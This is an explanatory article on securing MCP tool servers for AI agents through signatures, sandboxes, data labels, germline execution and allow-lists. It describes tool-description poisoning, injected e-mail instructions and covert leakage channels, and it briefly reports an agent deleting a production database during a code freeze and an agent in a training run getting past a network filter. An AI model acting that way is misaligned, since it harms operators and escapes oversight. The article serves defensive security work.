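In Sharif's MCPS, a tool's author signs the tool's name, description and inputs, and optionally the author's web address. Sharif includes the description because poisoning attacks mainly target it. The host stores a digest of the signed content. When the host reconnects, it compares the new digest with the stored one. If they differ, it can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the change, though Sharif recommends against accepting it at the higher trust levels. The signature doesn't cover the tool's annotations, so a mail server could relabel `delete` as read-only without changing the digest.

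MCPS also signs every message between host and server. Each message carries the time and a random number. The receiver rejects a message if it repeats a number already seen or is too old (by default, more than five minutes, plus one minute for inaccurate clocks). An attacker who records a signed call therefore can't send it again later. Each side identifies itself with a "passport", a signed credential that ties its key to a web address.

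The host and server agree on one of five trust levels. L0 has no verification, as in MCP today. L1 requires signed messages and a passport from any trust authority, the term for a service that issues passports. L2 requires the passport to come from an authority the verifier already trusts. L3 requires a valid signature on every tool definition, and the authority must have confirmed that the passport's holder controls the address. L4 adds identification of both sides, live checks for revoked passports, and a security audit by the authority. That audit is a human judgement made on a certain date, much like an allow-list entry, although the signature ties it to a key.

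*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing each tool call. When the model generates a tool call, the software writes a manifest listing the task, the tool, the permissions requested and the time. It checks the manifest against the organisation's policy, and a protected module signs it only if it passes every rule. A verifier then checks the signature before the tool runs, and the software adds the manifest to a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. The key belongs to the system that runs the agent, so the signature shows that the call passed policy and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not who wrote the tool.

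The reported overhead is low. The median check took 1.9 milliseconds with the fastest of three models, and no check took more than 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices, which are small computers near the user. Throughput fell by less than 5%. Jamshidi and colleagues then switched off parts of the system in turn. The full system accepted 0.8% of the invalid manifests they injected. Without signing it accepted 18.7%, and without the timestamp check it caught 22.8% of replayed manifests, down from 99.1%.

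These figures need caution. The main workloads were synthetic, and the paper's table of settings still has placeholders such as "specify actual value", including one for the signature scheme, so nobody could reproduce the timings exactly. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded at every scale, and the paper attributes many of the failures to delays between revoking a key and updating the verifiers. If one in five of an agent's calls failed this way, an office would probably switch the checks off. The 0.8% is also far too high for broken cryptography to explain, so the errors presumably came from the policy rules, the timing or the code.

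Another approach is to sign the build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program. Sigstore is an open-source signing service that frees developers from managing long-lived keys. A developer or automated build proves its identity through an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and gets a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. GitHub can add an attestation of which source code and build procedure produced the program.

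Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes how its product ToolHive applies this to tool servers. ToolHive runs each server in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and restricts what it can reach. Before starting a server from its own catalogue, ToolHive computes the container's fingerprint, finds the matching signatures and attestations, and checks them against the details listed in the catalogue. For GitHub's server, those details include the official source repository and the exact build procedure. A container that an attacker built elsewhere would fail this check even if it had the right name.

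This check still starts with a list, because someone at Stacklok had to decide which repository is the official one. But the list entry now leads to evidence about the program's contents. This account comes from Stacklok, which sells security software, though the check uses public signing infrastructure that other companies can also use.

### Definitions, packages and running servers

A host can draw different conclusions depending on which object is signed, although people sometimes talk about "signed tools" as if all of these schemes gave the same assurance.

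| Signed object | What the host can establish | What can still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Server document (Metere) | A trusted key vouches for this server at this clearance | The tools' descriptions and code |
| Tool definition (Sharif) | `read_pages` has the name, description and inputs its author signed | The code behind it |
| Tool call (Jamshidi and colleagues) | The request passed policy and is intact | The tool that receives it |
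| Package (Stacklok) | The program came from the expected source and build | Code that the program fetches after it starts |
| Running server (hardware attestation) | The machine loaded particular software | What happens to data it sends elsewhere |

For a server on the user's own machine, a signed package provides substantial protection because the host starts the same file it checked. The main exception is a program that downloads part of its code while running. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its core functions from an outside site, so an attacker who controls that site can change the tool without changing the package.

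Even a perfect match shows only where the program came from. As *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out, if a release contains a routine that leaks data, the publisher's signature covers that routine too. Sharif warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

Remote servers are harder to verify because the host never receives the program. The scanning company could sign an accurate description of `read_pages`, publish a clean, attested package, and run different code on its own machines. Metere's document has a `version` field, but nothing ties its value to the code that answers the call.

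Closing that gap requires attestation from the machine itself. Some processors can run software in a protected area, compute a digest of what they load there, and sign the digest with a key that the manufacturer built in. A host could ask the scanning server for this signed digest and compare it with the digest of the published package. The host would need to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the publisher would have to release a package whose digest the host could match. None of the four proposals does this. Jamshidi and colleagues mention remote attestation and protected hardware, but only as defences against a compromised model runtime or a malicious verification server, which they leave outside their scope.

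The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, distinguishes this problem from the ones that the July revision of MCP addressed. Authorization determines whether a client may make a call. Logs let an operator see what happens in its own system, but they are only as reliable as whoever keeps them. Neither lets an outsider who distrusts the operator verify what happened. The office is in this position with the scanning company, whose own logs would be poor evidence that it hadn't kept the payroll sheet.

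### Can signatures wait?

Engineers who favour simple rules can reply that most of this is premature. An allow-list already blocks servers that nobody has approved, so it stops both impostors with similar addresses and abandoned packages that a coding agent picks from memory. Forged documents are a problem only for hosts that accept documents.

The reply works for unlisted servers, but it fails for a listed tool that changes after approval. Suppose an intruder gets into the scanning company's web server and adds a line to the description of `read_pages` telling the model to include password-reset messages. The address, server name and tool name stay the same, so the server list and the tool list both permit the call. If the host required a signed definition, the intruder would also need the author's private key. A careful publisher keeps that key on an offline machine, so breaking into the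 web server would not be enough.

The new owner of the company, by contrast, gets the key along with everything else, so any change the owner makes will carry a valid signature. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a scheme called ETDI that addresses this. For every functional change, the publisher must issue a new version with a new signature, and someone must authorize the tool again before the host will use it. The host checks the signature when it loads the tool and again at each call.

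A host could catch both changes without a signature by storing a digest of the approved definition. This needs no help from the publisher and is the best argument for waiting. But an unsigned digest shows only that something changed. An administrator who sees 20 changed tools cannot distinguish the publishers' routine updates from an intruder's edits, and will be tempted to approve them all. A signature lets the administrator tell them apart, as long as the signing key is safe. It also helps at the first connection, when a host that relies on stored digests has nothing to compare against and may accept a definition that an attacker has already poisoned.

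If the scanning company changes only the code on its own machines, signed definitions are no better than an allow-list. Metere accepts a similar limit for his own proposal. His checks verify the server's identity when the host connects, and a separate monitor would detect later changes in the tools by comparing each one with the first version it received after admission. The verified identity would prevent an impostor from supplying that first version, but the monitor could still check only what the server sends it.

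The case for requiring signatures is strongest for local packages and tool definitions, because the host receives what it needs to check. For remote code, the host would need hardware attestation, which very few tool publishers could supply today.

### Why adoption is slow

None of these proposals is part of MCP. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces the problem to the protocol's design and identifies three basic weaknesses. One is the lack of capability attestation, which lets a server claim any permissions.

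A publisher that wants to sign today has no agreed format to use. Jamshidi and colleagues, Metere, and Sharif each define their own documents, and Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies another system with message signing and detection of changed definitions. A host that supports one of them gets no benefit from the others. Metere argues that this is why his system belongs in the standard, even though a company can add it without anyone's permission. Only the maintainers of MCP can settle on a format that every host will check for.

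His specification also shows why a format needs outside review. According to the text, hosts are to ignore fields they don't recognise, but the formal schema in the appendix forbids extra fields. Two programmers could both follow the specification and disagree about whether to accept a document with an extra field.

Publishers also have little reason to sign first, because signing takes work and gains them nothing until hosts check the signatures. A host that insisted on signatures would lose access to most of the servers its users want. Even Metere's product has to make an exception for Google's mail server. By default, ToolHive warns when verification fails but starts the server anyway, a setting Stacklok recommends for organisations that are still migrating.

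Someone also has to distribute the keys. Browser makers maintain a common set of authorities for web addresses, and most users never think about it, but tool servers have no equivalent. Sharif lets any organisation run its own trust authority, which avoids dependence on one company but leaves each host's administrator to decide which authorities to trust. An office with two servers can manage this by telephone, but a company with 300 would need staff for it.

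Revocation, or withdrawing a key or credential before it expires, is harder still. Metere's system has no online way to do it yet, so each administrator has to hear about a stolen key and remove it by hand. MCPS has signed lists of revoked passports, which hosts refresh every five minutes by default. At L4, a host must fail closed when it cannot reach the revocation service and has no recent answer stored. This is safe, but an outage at the trust authority could stop every L4 tool in the company. The failed verifications that Jamshidi and colleagues measured suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

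The proposals are also at an early stage. Metere's paper is a preprint from June 2026, although his product already uses the system. He writes that he has not yet submitted the specification to MCP's maintainers, but in the acknowledgements he cites a companion proposal that has a number in the project's repository.

MCPS is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. The IETF's page for the March version shows no working group stream and no consensus, and "Standards Track" on the cover is the status Sharif hopes for. Drafts expire after six months. Sharif issued a new version on 21 August 2026 that runs until 22 February 2027, though its text still gives the old September expiry date. A supplier that advertises "IETF-standard tool signing" because of this draft would be misleading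 its customers.

Build provenance is the furthest along, since Sigstore and GitHub's attestations already work for ordinary software. An organisation that runs its tool servers in containers could require it now by changing ToolHive's setting from `warn` to `enabled`, though it would lose any server whose publisher doesn't sign. For remote servers, it could start with those its own teams operate, put its own keys in the trust root, and write a signing requirement into the next contract with a supplier such as the scanning company. Public servers would have to run unsigned alongside them for some time.

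## The case for confining tools whoever wrote them

A tool server can leak only the data it can read, and only to the addresses it can reach, whether it is a signed server from a well-known company or an unsigned one from a stranger. Engineers who favour confinement therefore set those limits first and treat the author's identity as secondary. They argue that an organisation can use allow-lists and signatures to identify whose tool it is running, but that the harm depends on what the tool can reach and send.

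Signatures did not prevent the XZ backdoor of 2024, cited in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, in which signed releases of a widely used compression library contained hidden malicious code. Harm may also occur without a malicious author. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that deleted a live production database during a code freeze, simply because it had access. A limit on access applies equally to a dishonest author, an intruder and a confused agent, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

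Administrators can also set such limits without reading code. Few offices can vet a scanning tool and all the packages it depends on, but anyone there can tell that it doesn't need access to the payroll folder.

Confinement works best when the server runs on a machine the organisation controls. Suppose the office has installed the scanning company's server on its own computer. The `read_pages` tool still sends pages to the outside text-recognition company, at `ocr.example.com`.

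### File and network limits

Inside a sandbox, the scanning server no longer has the host's full access to the employee's files. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection against a policy that the tool cannot change. A simplified policy for the scanning server might be:

```json
{
  "read": ["/office/scans"],
  "write": [],
  "connect": ["ocr.example.com:443"]
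}
```

The server can now read scans and send them to the text-recognition company. If hidden code tries to open the payroll folder or contact an attacker's machine, the operating system blocks it.

AgentBound applies this idea to MCP servers, with a design borrowed from Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. Each server has a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and an enforcement program runs the server within those limits without changing its code. One of the designers' examples is a server that looks like an ordinary Google Maps tool but contacts an attacker's address instead of Google's when the agent calls it. The tool's description doesn't reveal the switch, but the enforcement program would block the connection if the manifest listed only Google's address.

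Bühler and colleagues built a generator that derives manifests from a server's source code. They collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes, though developers who answer such requests may not be typical. As with server lists, people will notice a manifest that blocks too much, but probably not one that permits too much.

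AgentBound's enforcement added only 0.6 milliseconds on average, and it stopped malicious test servers from attacking system resources and sending data out. However, it covers only attacks that touch files, the network or the operating system. A sandbox around the scanning server would not stop a poisoned tool description from steering the model to misuse the mail server.

The operating system may also enforce a policy less precisely than the administrator expects. On Linux, MCP Armor, another sandbox for tool servers, applies its network rule by port number, not by host name. Port 443 carries most encrypted web traffic, so a rule written to allow one company's address could let a tool reach almost any website. MCP Armor also inherits any flaw in the operating system's sandbox. Network filters can also fail in use. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got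 past one and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

*Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a study of how data moves through MCP servers, recommends combining allow-lists, sandboxes, file restrictions and controls on outgoing traffic. It also warns against assuming a tool's output is harmless, since the agent may pass that output to another tool.

Even a flawless sandbox leaves the permitted address open. If somebody saves a payroll sheet in the scans folder, the scanning server can send it to the text-recognition company. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe the same problem with mail. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

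### Labels that follow the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate that can only allow or block an agent's use of a resource. Information-flow control adds labels that stay with the data after it passes the gate, so the host can base its decision on the document as well as the address.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list who may read a piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was.

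| Data | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's invoice | Employee, finance department, text-recognition company | Untrusted |
| Payroll sheet | Employee, HR department | Trusted |
| A summary of both | Employee | Untrusted |

Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model checks these labels. It can block data from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, so the payroll sheet would not go to the text-recognition company even though the company's address is on every list. It can also block a consequential action, such as deleting messages, if untrusted text may have influenced the decision.

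For this to work, the administrator has to record that `read_pages` shares its input with the text-recognition company, because MCP has no field for that. Somebody also has to label the documents correctly. If the host labels everything in the scans folder as an invoice, a payroll sheet saved there will pass the check.

Labels can also quickly halt an agent. Once the model has read a stranger's e-mail, that e-mail may have influenced any later tool call, so the host has to block every consequential action. The usual solution is to keep the e-mail away from the model that makes the plan.

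CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from e-mails and documents. The interpreter that runs the program makes the tool calls and tags each extracted fact with its source and permitted readers. A policy function checks the tags before each call and allows or denies it.

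Suppose the landlord's e-mail contains a hidden instruction to delete the finance department's messages. The planning model never reads the e-mail, so it doesn't add `delete` to the plan. The second model can't add a step, but the instruction might lead it to extract the wrong amount, and the draft reply would then contain a wrong figure.

FIDES is more flexible. The planning model can read untrusted text when a task requires it, but the host then treats the conversation as untrusted and restricts later actions. The planning model can also ask the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an e-mail requests a meeting. The one-bit answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

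### What label checks stop, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired these tasks with the benchmark's 36 attack goals. Without label checks, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's instructions 152 times. With the checks on, neither that agent nor FIDES did so.

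The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An office doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose, so it would have to mark far more data as untrusted or accept some risk.

The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Without attacks or checks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. With checks, it completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. These figures are for GPT-4o, an old model by now. With the stronger o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, so current models would probably lose less. But a better model can't prevent every failure, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy was supposed to prevent.

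Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to labels. In practice, an agent without labels must get a person's approval for many consequential actions, while an agent with labels needs approval only when a call fails a check. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. This count assumes a person would approve every blocked call in a successful task.

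Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans, and can ask a person to vouch for a document rather than for each action. For an e-mail with a ten-item to-do list, one approval can replace ten prompts. This should help with consent fatigue, but it makes that one decision more important, because a person who approves the e-mail without noticing hidden text also approves the instructions in that text.

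CaMeL takes more engineering work than an allow-list. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), it needs its own Python interpreter and limits agents to a subset of Python that excludes user-defined functions. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that an organisation with hundreds of tools would have to maintain a policy function for each. They also estimate that processing ten e-mails with the second model could take more than ten seconds, though they base this on published response times for GPT-4. A newer system, *APPA* (2026), can handle tools that nobody has labelled yet, so an organisation could introduce labels gradually.

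All these systems have a weakness when tools come from strangers. Kolluri and colleagues state that their design, like CaMeL and FIDES, depends on the tools themselves being trustworthy. These designs are meant to protect trustworthy tools from hostile data. The formal guarantees in *APPA* also do not cover malformed external tools.

### A separate copy for each destination

Suppose the scanning server has another tool that straightens crooked pages without sending them anywhere. The employee uses it on a payroll sheet in the morning, and in the afternoon the assistant sends the landlord's invoice to `read_pages`. Hosts usually keep a local server running for the whole session, so a malicious server could store the payroll sheet and send it to the text-recognition company with the invoice. The sandbox would permit the connection, and the label check would cover only the invoice, because the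 host supplied nothing else for this call.

The same leak can happen within one call. If the assistant has the server compare the invoice with the payroll sheet, the server needs both documents, and it could send both to a company that is allowed to see only the invoice.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* proposes a defence called germline execution. When the office installs a tool, the host verifies its signature and starts it in a clean process, the germline, which never receives user data. For each call, the host makes one or more temporary copies of the germline, gives each copy only the documents that its destination may see, and destroys the copy after use. Any hidden code still runs, but it can leak only what the destination was already entitled to see.

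When the assistant compares the two documents, the host makes two copies.

| Copy | What it receives | Where its output can go |
|---|---|---|
| First | The invoice, and the payroll sheet's name without its contents | The text-recognition company |
| Second | Both documents in full | The assistant |

Neither copy can use the network directly. A broker, a trusted program outside the copies, sends the first copy's request and records the reply. If the second copy makes the same request, the broker gives it the recorded reply without contacting the company again. If the second copy makes a different request, the broker withholds it, returns a placeholder and logs a possible leak. The host can later rerun the tool to find out whether the payroll sheet caused the difference.

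A tool can also leak information through whether it sends a request at all. If the host made a copy for the text-recognition company only when the tool tried to contact it, the tool could signal one bit of a secret by contacting the company or not. When the researchers tested this variant, the receiving server recovered all 64 bits of a secret. Germline execution instead makes copies for all the destinations the tool declared in advance, before any copy reads a document. With this change, the server recovered none of the secret.

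The researchers also prove a general guarantee, called sink noninterference. If two calls differ only in the contents of documents that a destination may not see, and stored data and earlier replies are the same, the destination receives the same requests in the same order. This holds however the tool's author wrote the code, provided that the labels, the broker and the operating system are correct and the copies cannot communicate with each other.

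### Leaks through a permitted destination

To test existing confinement, the researchers used MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program that Meta released in May 2026. It limits which files a tool can open, which programs it can start and which destinations it can contact. Its strongest settings enforce these limits inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

In one experiment, a validly signed text-recognition tool handled six calls involving HR, board, finance and public documents. The tool did its advertised job, but it also included data from the HR and board documents in a request to a text-recognition service that was allowed to receive only finance documents. The policy permitted connections to that service. The tool leaked the data in all three trials under each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations.

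A different test tool tried to send data directly to an unlisted machine. The four configurations with kernel controls blocked it every time. MCPGuard-Dynamic limits where a tool can connect, but Meta did not design it to track which documents the tool sends there. Germline execution prevented the text-recognition tool's leak in the same test.

The researchers then had a language model write more leaking tools, and kept 91 that did their advertised job and leaked when no defence was in place. A destination allow-list stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's machine and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. That is 78% overall, but the figure depends entirely on the mix of tools, and an attacker who knows the list can choose a permitted destination every time. The researchers detected no leaks from any of the 91 under germline execution.

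A larger experiment compared six defences on 51 attack cases, with three runs of each. The researchers put a unique marker in each protected document and recorded whether the marker reached an unauthorised destination.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check with a fixed publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus labels on tool replies | 108 | 70.6% |
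| The same, plus file and network limits | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a fresh process for each call | 15 | 9.8% |
| One temporary copy per call, holding every document | 9 | 5.9% |
| Germline execution | 0 | 0% |

File and network limits removed more than half of the remaining leaks, and restarting the tool for each call removed most of the rest. Nine leaks occurred when a single temporary copy received all the documents in a call, which is why separate copies matter.

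The researchers also tested CaMeL's published code with a tool that stored a private e-mail during one call and returned it in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply as public and would have let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. This happened only when the person setting up CaMeL had declared the tool free of side effects, but an administrator could easily believe that of a signed tool.

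The researchers tested their own system against attacks that they wrote or generated, and used their own versions of most of the comparison defences in the table. The attacks are not a sample of what real attackers do, so 74.5% is not an estimate of the chance that a signed tool will leak. The 153 runs are 51 cases repeated three times, so zero leaks is weaker evidence than it would be from 153 different cases. The proof provides better support because it covers any tool that meets its assumptions. The researchers plan to release their code with the conference version of the paper, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the work.

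The guarantee does not cover timing, so a tool might still leak information through when it sends a request. Running the copies one after another reduced one timing channel between them from about 40 bits a second to at most 0.61, but did not close it. The guarantee also does not cover harmful commands to a permitted service. A request to delete every message in a mailbox may contain no confidential data, so germline execution could let it through. The office would still need a tool list that leaves out `delete`.

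### Effort, speed and broken tools

The available speed figures come from different machines and workloads, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Measure | Work for the organisation | Added time | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and tool lists | Approve each server and tool | A short text comparison | New servers and renamed tools |
| Signatures | Manage keys and find publishers that sign | 1.9 ms for a median check in the fastest setup that Jamshidi and colleagues tested | Servers without signatures |
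| Sandbox | Write or check a manifest for each local server | 0.6 ms on average in AgentBound | Tools that need an unlisted file or address |
| Data labels | Label documents and write rules for tools | Extra model calls, possibly several seconds | Tasks that require acting on untrusted text |
| Germline execution | Label documents and check declared destinations | About 10 to 49 ms when one copy is enough | Tools that keep data in their own memory |

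Speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor for or against sandboxes or germline execution. In tests with a language model choosing the tools, a typical task took 2.04 seconds under germline execution and between 1.81 and 1.97 seconds under the other defences. Calls that need several copies take longer, by roughly 56 milliseconds a copy, but only 2 of the 33 calls in the researchers' ordinary workload needed more than one. An office with more varied access rules might need extra copies more often.

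Compatibility is a bigger concern. The researchers made 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers, and every result matched the unprotected server's except for clock times. One of the four, for the version-control program Git, could not start until they loosened a file restriction. A tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as a login, must store it through the broker, because each copy of the tool starts without data from earlier calls. Some publishers would therefore have to rewrite their tools.

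A sandbox comes closest to an allow-list in the effort it takes. It needs nothing from the publisher, and an administrator can start with a single server. It also limits the damage if an approved server is malicious, which a list or a signature cannot do. Administrators therefore have little reason to wait for signatures before sandboxing local servers. But a sandbox doesn't replace a list or a signature. The office still has to decide which servers to run, and MCP Armor, for example, does not check who wrote or signed a tool.

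Labels require much more work, and the lost tasks on AgentDojo suggest that they would frustrate many users. They better suit an assistant that handles payroll or medical records, because the organisation may already classify its documents and would otherwise have to approve many actions by hand. Germline execution needs the same labels, and so far exists only as a research prototype for Python servers on Linux.

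If the scanning company runs the server on its own machines, the office can't sandbox or copy it. Germline execution can still restrict what the host sends, and it labels every reply as though it contained the most sensitive data the server may receive. This labeling is safe but crude. In one test, it blocked all three public posts that used a harmless remote tool's replies, while ordinary labels blocked only one. Labels can keep the payroll sheet from reaching the scanning company, but once the company has the invoice, the office can only rely on its contract.

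## Whether a list entry identifies the code that runs

An office that requires signatures and sandboxes its tools still has to decide which servers to run, so it needs a list. Engineers disagree about how much a match between a server and a list entry proves.

The entry stores an attribute of the server, such as its name or web address, rather than the code the reviewer examined. A match is misleading if the code has changed but the attribute hasn't. How easily that can happen depends on which attribute the administrator chose and who controls it.

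Administrators faced the same choice with ordinary programs. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by NIST, the US standards agency, compares the attributes an allow-list can use to identify a program. It calls a file path very weak on its own, because any malicious file in the approved folder will run. A filename is no better, since an infected file keeps its name. File size is also weak, because attackers can build a malicious file of the right size.

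In their guide, Sedgewick and colleagues prefer two stronger attributes, the publisher's signature and a cryptographic hash (the kind of digest described earlier). A hash identifies one exact file, so it stops matching when the publisher issues a patch. A rule that accepts anything a given publisher has signed keeps working after a patch, but it also admits old versions with known flaws and every other product the company signs. They therefore recommend using both. When a patch arrives, the administrator checks its signature to confirm it is genuine, then adds its hash to the list.

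Tool servers are harder to identify than the programs NIST had in mind. The host has no file to hash for a remote server, and it may assemble a local server from dozens of packages at startup. The table roughly ranks what a rule can match, from weakest to strongest.

| What the rule matches | What can change while the rule still matches |
|---|---|
| Display name | The whole program |
| Package name | The version, the package's owner and the other packages it needs |
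| Web address | The code, the machine and the owner of the domain |
| Launch command | Anything the command downloads |
| Version number | The packages underneath and, on a remote server, all the code |
| Hash | Anything outside the hashed files |
| Publisher's signature | Anything the publisher signs, or a thief signs with its key |

The last two rows could go in either order, because a hash identifies the code more strictly and a signature gives better evidence of where it came from. A web address and a launch command are also hard to compare, since the address applies to remote servers and the command to local ones.

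### Names that someone else can use

Display names are weak identifiers partly because they are easy to imitate. UpGuard, a security company, points out that where names are case-sensitive, an attacker can register `hubspot` alongside the genuine `HubSpot`. Without a central registry that gives each name a single owner, users have to guess which one is real.

GitHub's older registry control matches only names and IDs. An employee could keep the approved ID in the configuration file but change the command beside it, so that the host starts a different program. A coding agent with permission to edit the file could presumably do the same. GitHub says the feature cannot yet strictly prevent people from installing servers outside the registry. The control helps guide cooperative staff to approved servers, but GitHub calls its managed settings file more secure.

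Amp matches local servers by package name, which is harder to fake because the package registry controls who may publish under each name. But Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* specifies that approval covers the name and not a version. If the office approves a package called `scan-server`, employees can run any release of it, including one from two years ago or one that a new owner publishes after taking over the package.

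Amp is much stricter about how the package starts. Developers usually start local servers with a package runner, such as `npx` or `uvx`, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. Runners accept options that can bring in other code even when the command still contains the approved name. Amp blocks options known to add packages, as well as attempts to use another package index, a direct web address or a local folder. It also refuses servers that set certain environment variables, such as `PATH`, which determines where the computer looks for programs.

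Amp permits other runner options for compatibility, so this part of the check is a deny-list inside an allow-list. A harmful option that Amp's engineers didn't anticipate would get through. The length of Amp's list also shows how much besides the name determines which code runs.

A package name can also keep working after the maintainers abandon the package. The abandoned servers that Glow Labs found still install under their old names. According to Zorz, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, allows a package to be removed only if it has one owner, no public package depends on it, and it was downloaded fewer than 300 times in the previous week. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week, so its owner can't remove it.

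### Addresses that change hands

For a remote server, the web address is usually the best attribute a list can use. Its main weakness is that the address belongs to whoever currently pays for the domain.

The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed by the leader of OX Security's research team, reports that OX collected 15,465 servers from five public registries and found that they shared 5,095 hostnames. Roughly 117 of the hostnames, or about 2.3%, no longer led anywhere. Six hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner of such a domain would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, and could get a valid TLS certificate for the domain.

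Six out of 5,095 is about one in 850, and OX didn't show that any organisation had one of these servers on an allow-list. An office can avoid most of this risk by deleting entries for servers that have stopped responding.

Another 0.45% of hostnames, about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which give a program on someone's own computer a public address. That person can replace the program without changing the address, and so can any company that runs a remote server on its own machines. As The Hacker News article points out, the code on a remote server can differ entirely from the code in its public repository, so reading the repository doesn't show which code the server runs.

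The host also relies on certificates to confirm that it has reached the listed address. Kudelski Security describes an October 2026 failure involving eight certificates that the Indian company eMudhra used to issue other certificates. Their private keys were so weak that anyone could work them out from public information and then issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who could also redirect the office's traffic could have posed as `scan.example.com`. eMudhra revoked the eight certificates a day after a researcher reported them, and nobody has confirmed an attack. But some programs don't check for revoked certificates and may keep accepting forgeries until the programs are updated.

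### One version, fifteen sets of packages

A list entry for a local server contains the command that starts it. Suppose the office runs the scanning server on its own computers. Any of these commands could be the approved one:

```
uvx scan-server@latest
uvx scan-server@2.3.1
docker run -i example/scan-server@sha256:(64 characters)
```

The first command stays the same even when the program it runs changes. Noma Security found that servers set to `@latest` fetch new package versions every time an agent loads them, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). An allow-list that requires an exact match for this command would still admit code that nobody in the office had seen.

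The second command fixes the release but not all the code that runs. Corelight's measurements, which Help Net Security published in November 2026, included one server on an administrator's workstation that was set to run a single fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of packages, though nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

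The changes came from how `uvx` installs software. One project's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the program needs. `uvx` ignored the file and used the package's declared dependencies. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it chose the versions of roughly 60 packages again from the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software.

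The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy rather than a new build. But the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days. Attackers who hijack a package may have only minutes or hours before someone removes the malicious version, so the number of rebuilds affects the chance of picking it up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious version of one of these packages stays available for three hours, that a rebuild during those hours would accept it, and that each computer rebuilds the server once every 48 hours. The chance that a given computer rebuilds during those hours is 3/48, or about 6%. If 20 computers rebuild at independent times, the chance that at least one rebuilds during those hours is 1 − (1 − 3/48)^20, or about 72%.

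Attackers target packages at this level. In June 2026, a worm hit MCP-themed packages on the Python Package Index and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes attackers publishing malicious versions of 18 JavaScript packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. The official MCP development kit for TypeScript indirectly depends on the compromised packages, so a server's author could have used them without choosing them.

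In Corelight's case, the servers on the workstation made more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. Malicious code in any of the servers' packages would have had the same access. Help Net Security reports no malicious code in the 15 sets.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, about two-thirds, the recommended installation fetched packages from a public registry, either at every launch or only at installation or build. The sample wasn't random, and a server that fetches packages only at installation changes much less often than one that fetches them at every launch. Corelight also sells security products and benefits when customers worry about this. But an administrator can easily check the basic finding by comparing a server's installed packages from one week to the next.

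### Freezing the packages

In Corelight's remedy, an administrator pins the server to one commit (a fixed snapshot of its source code), installs it once from a lock file that includes hashes, and turns off its update checks. The host then starts the installed copy without a package runner.

The two-week test mentioned earlier supports this method, since the package lists of all five servers stayed the same through 457 starts. But these were repeated starts of the same five installations, so the result mainly shows that nothing reinstalled or updated the packages. It doesn't show how the servers behaved or whether the frozen code was safe.

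A container offers another way to do this. The third command above identifies the container by its digest, which covers the program and the packages installed inside it. If the publisher builds a new container with newer packages, that container has a different digest, so the old command does not fetch it. An allow-list that matches this command exactly therefore works much like a list of hashes, without a separate hash setting.

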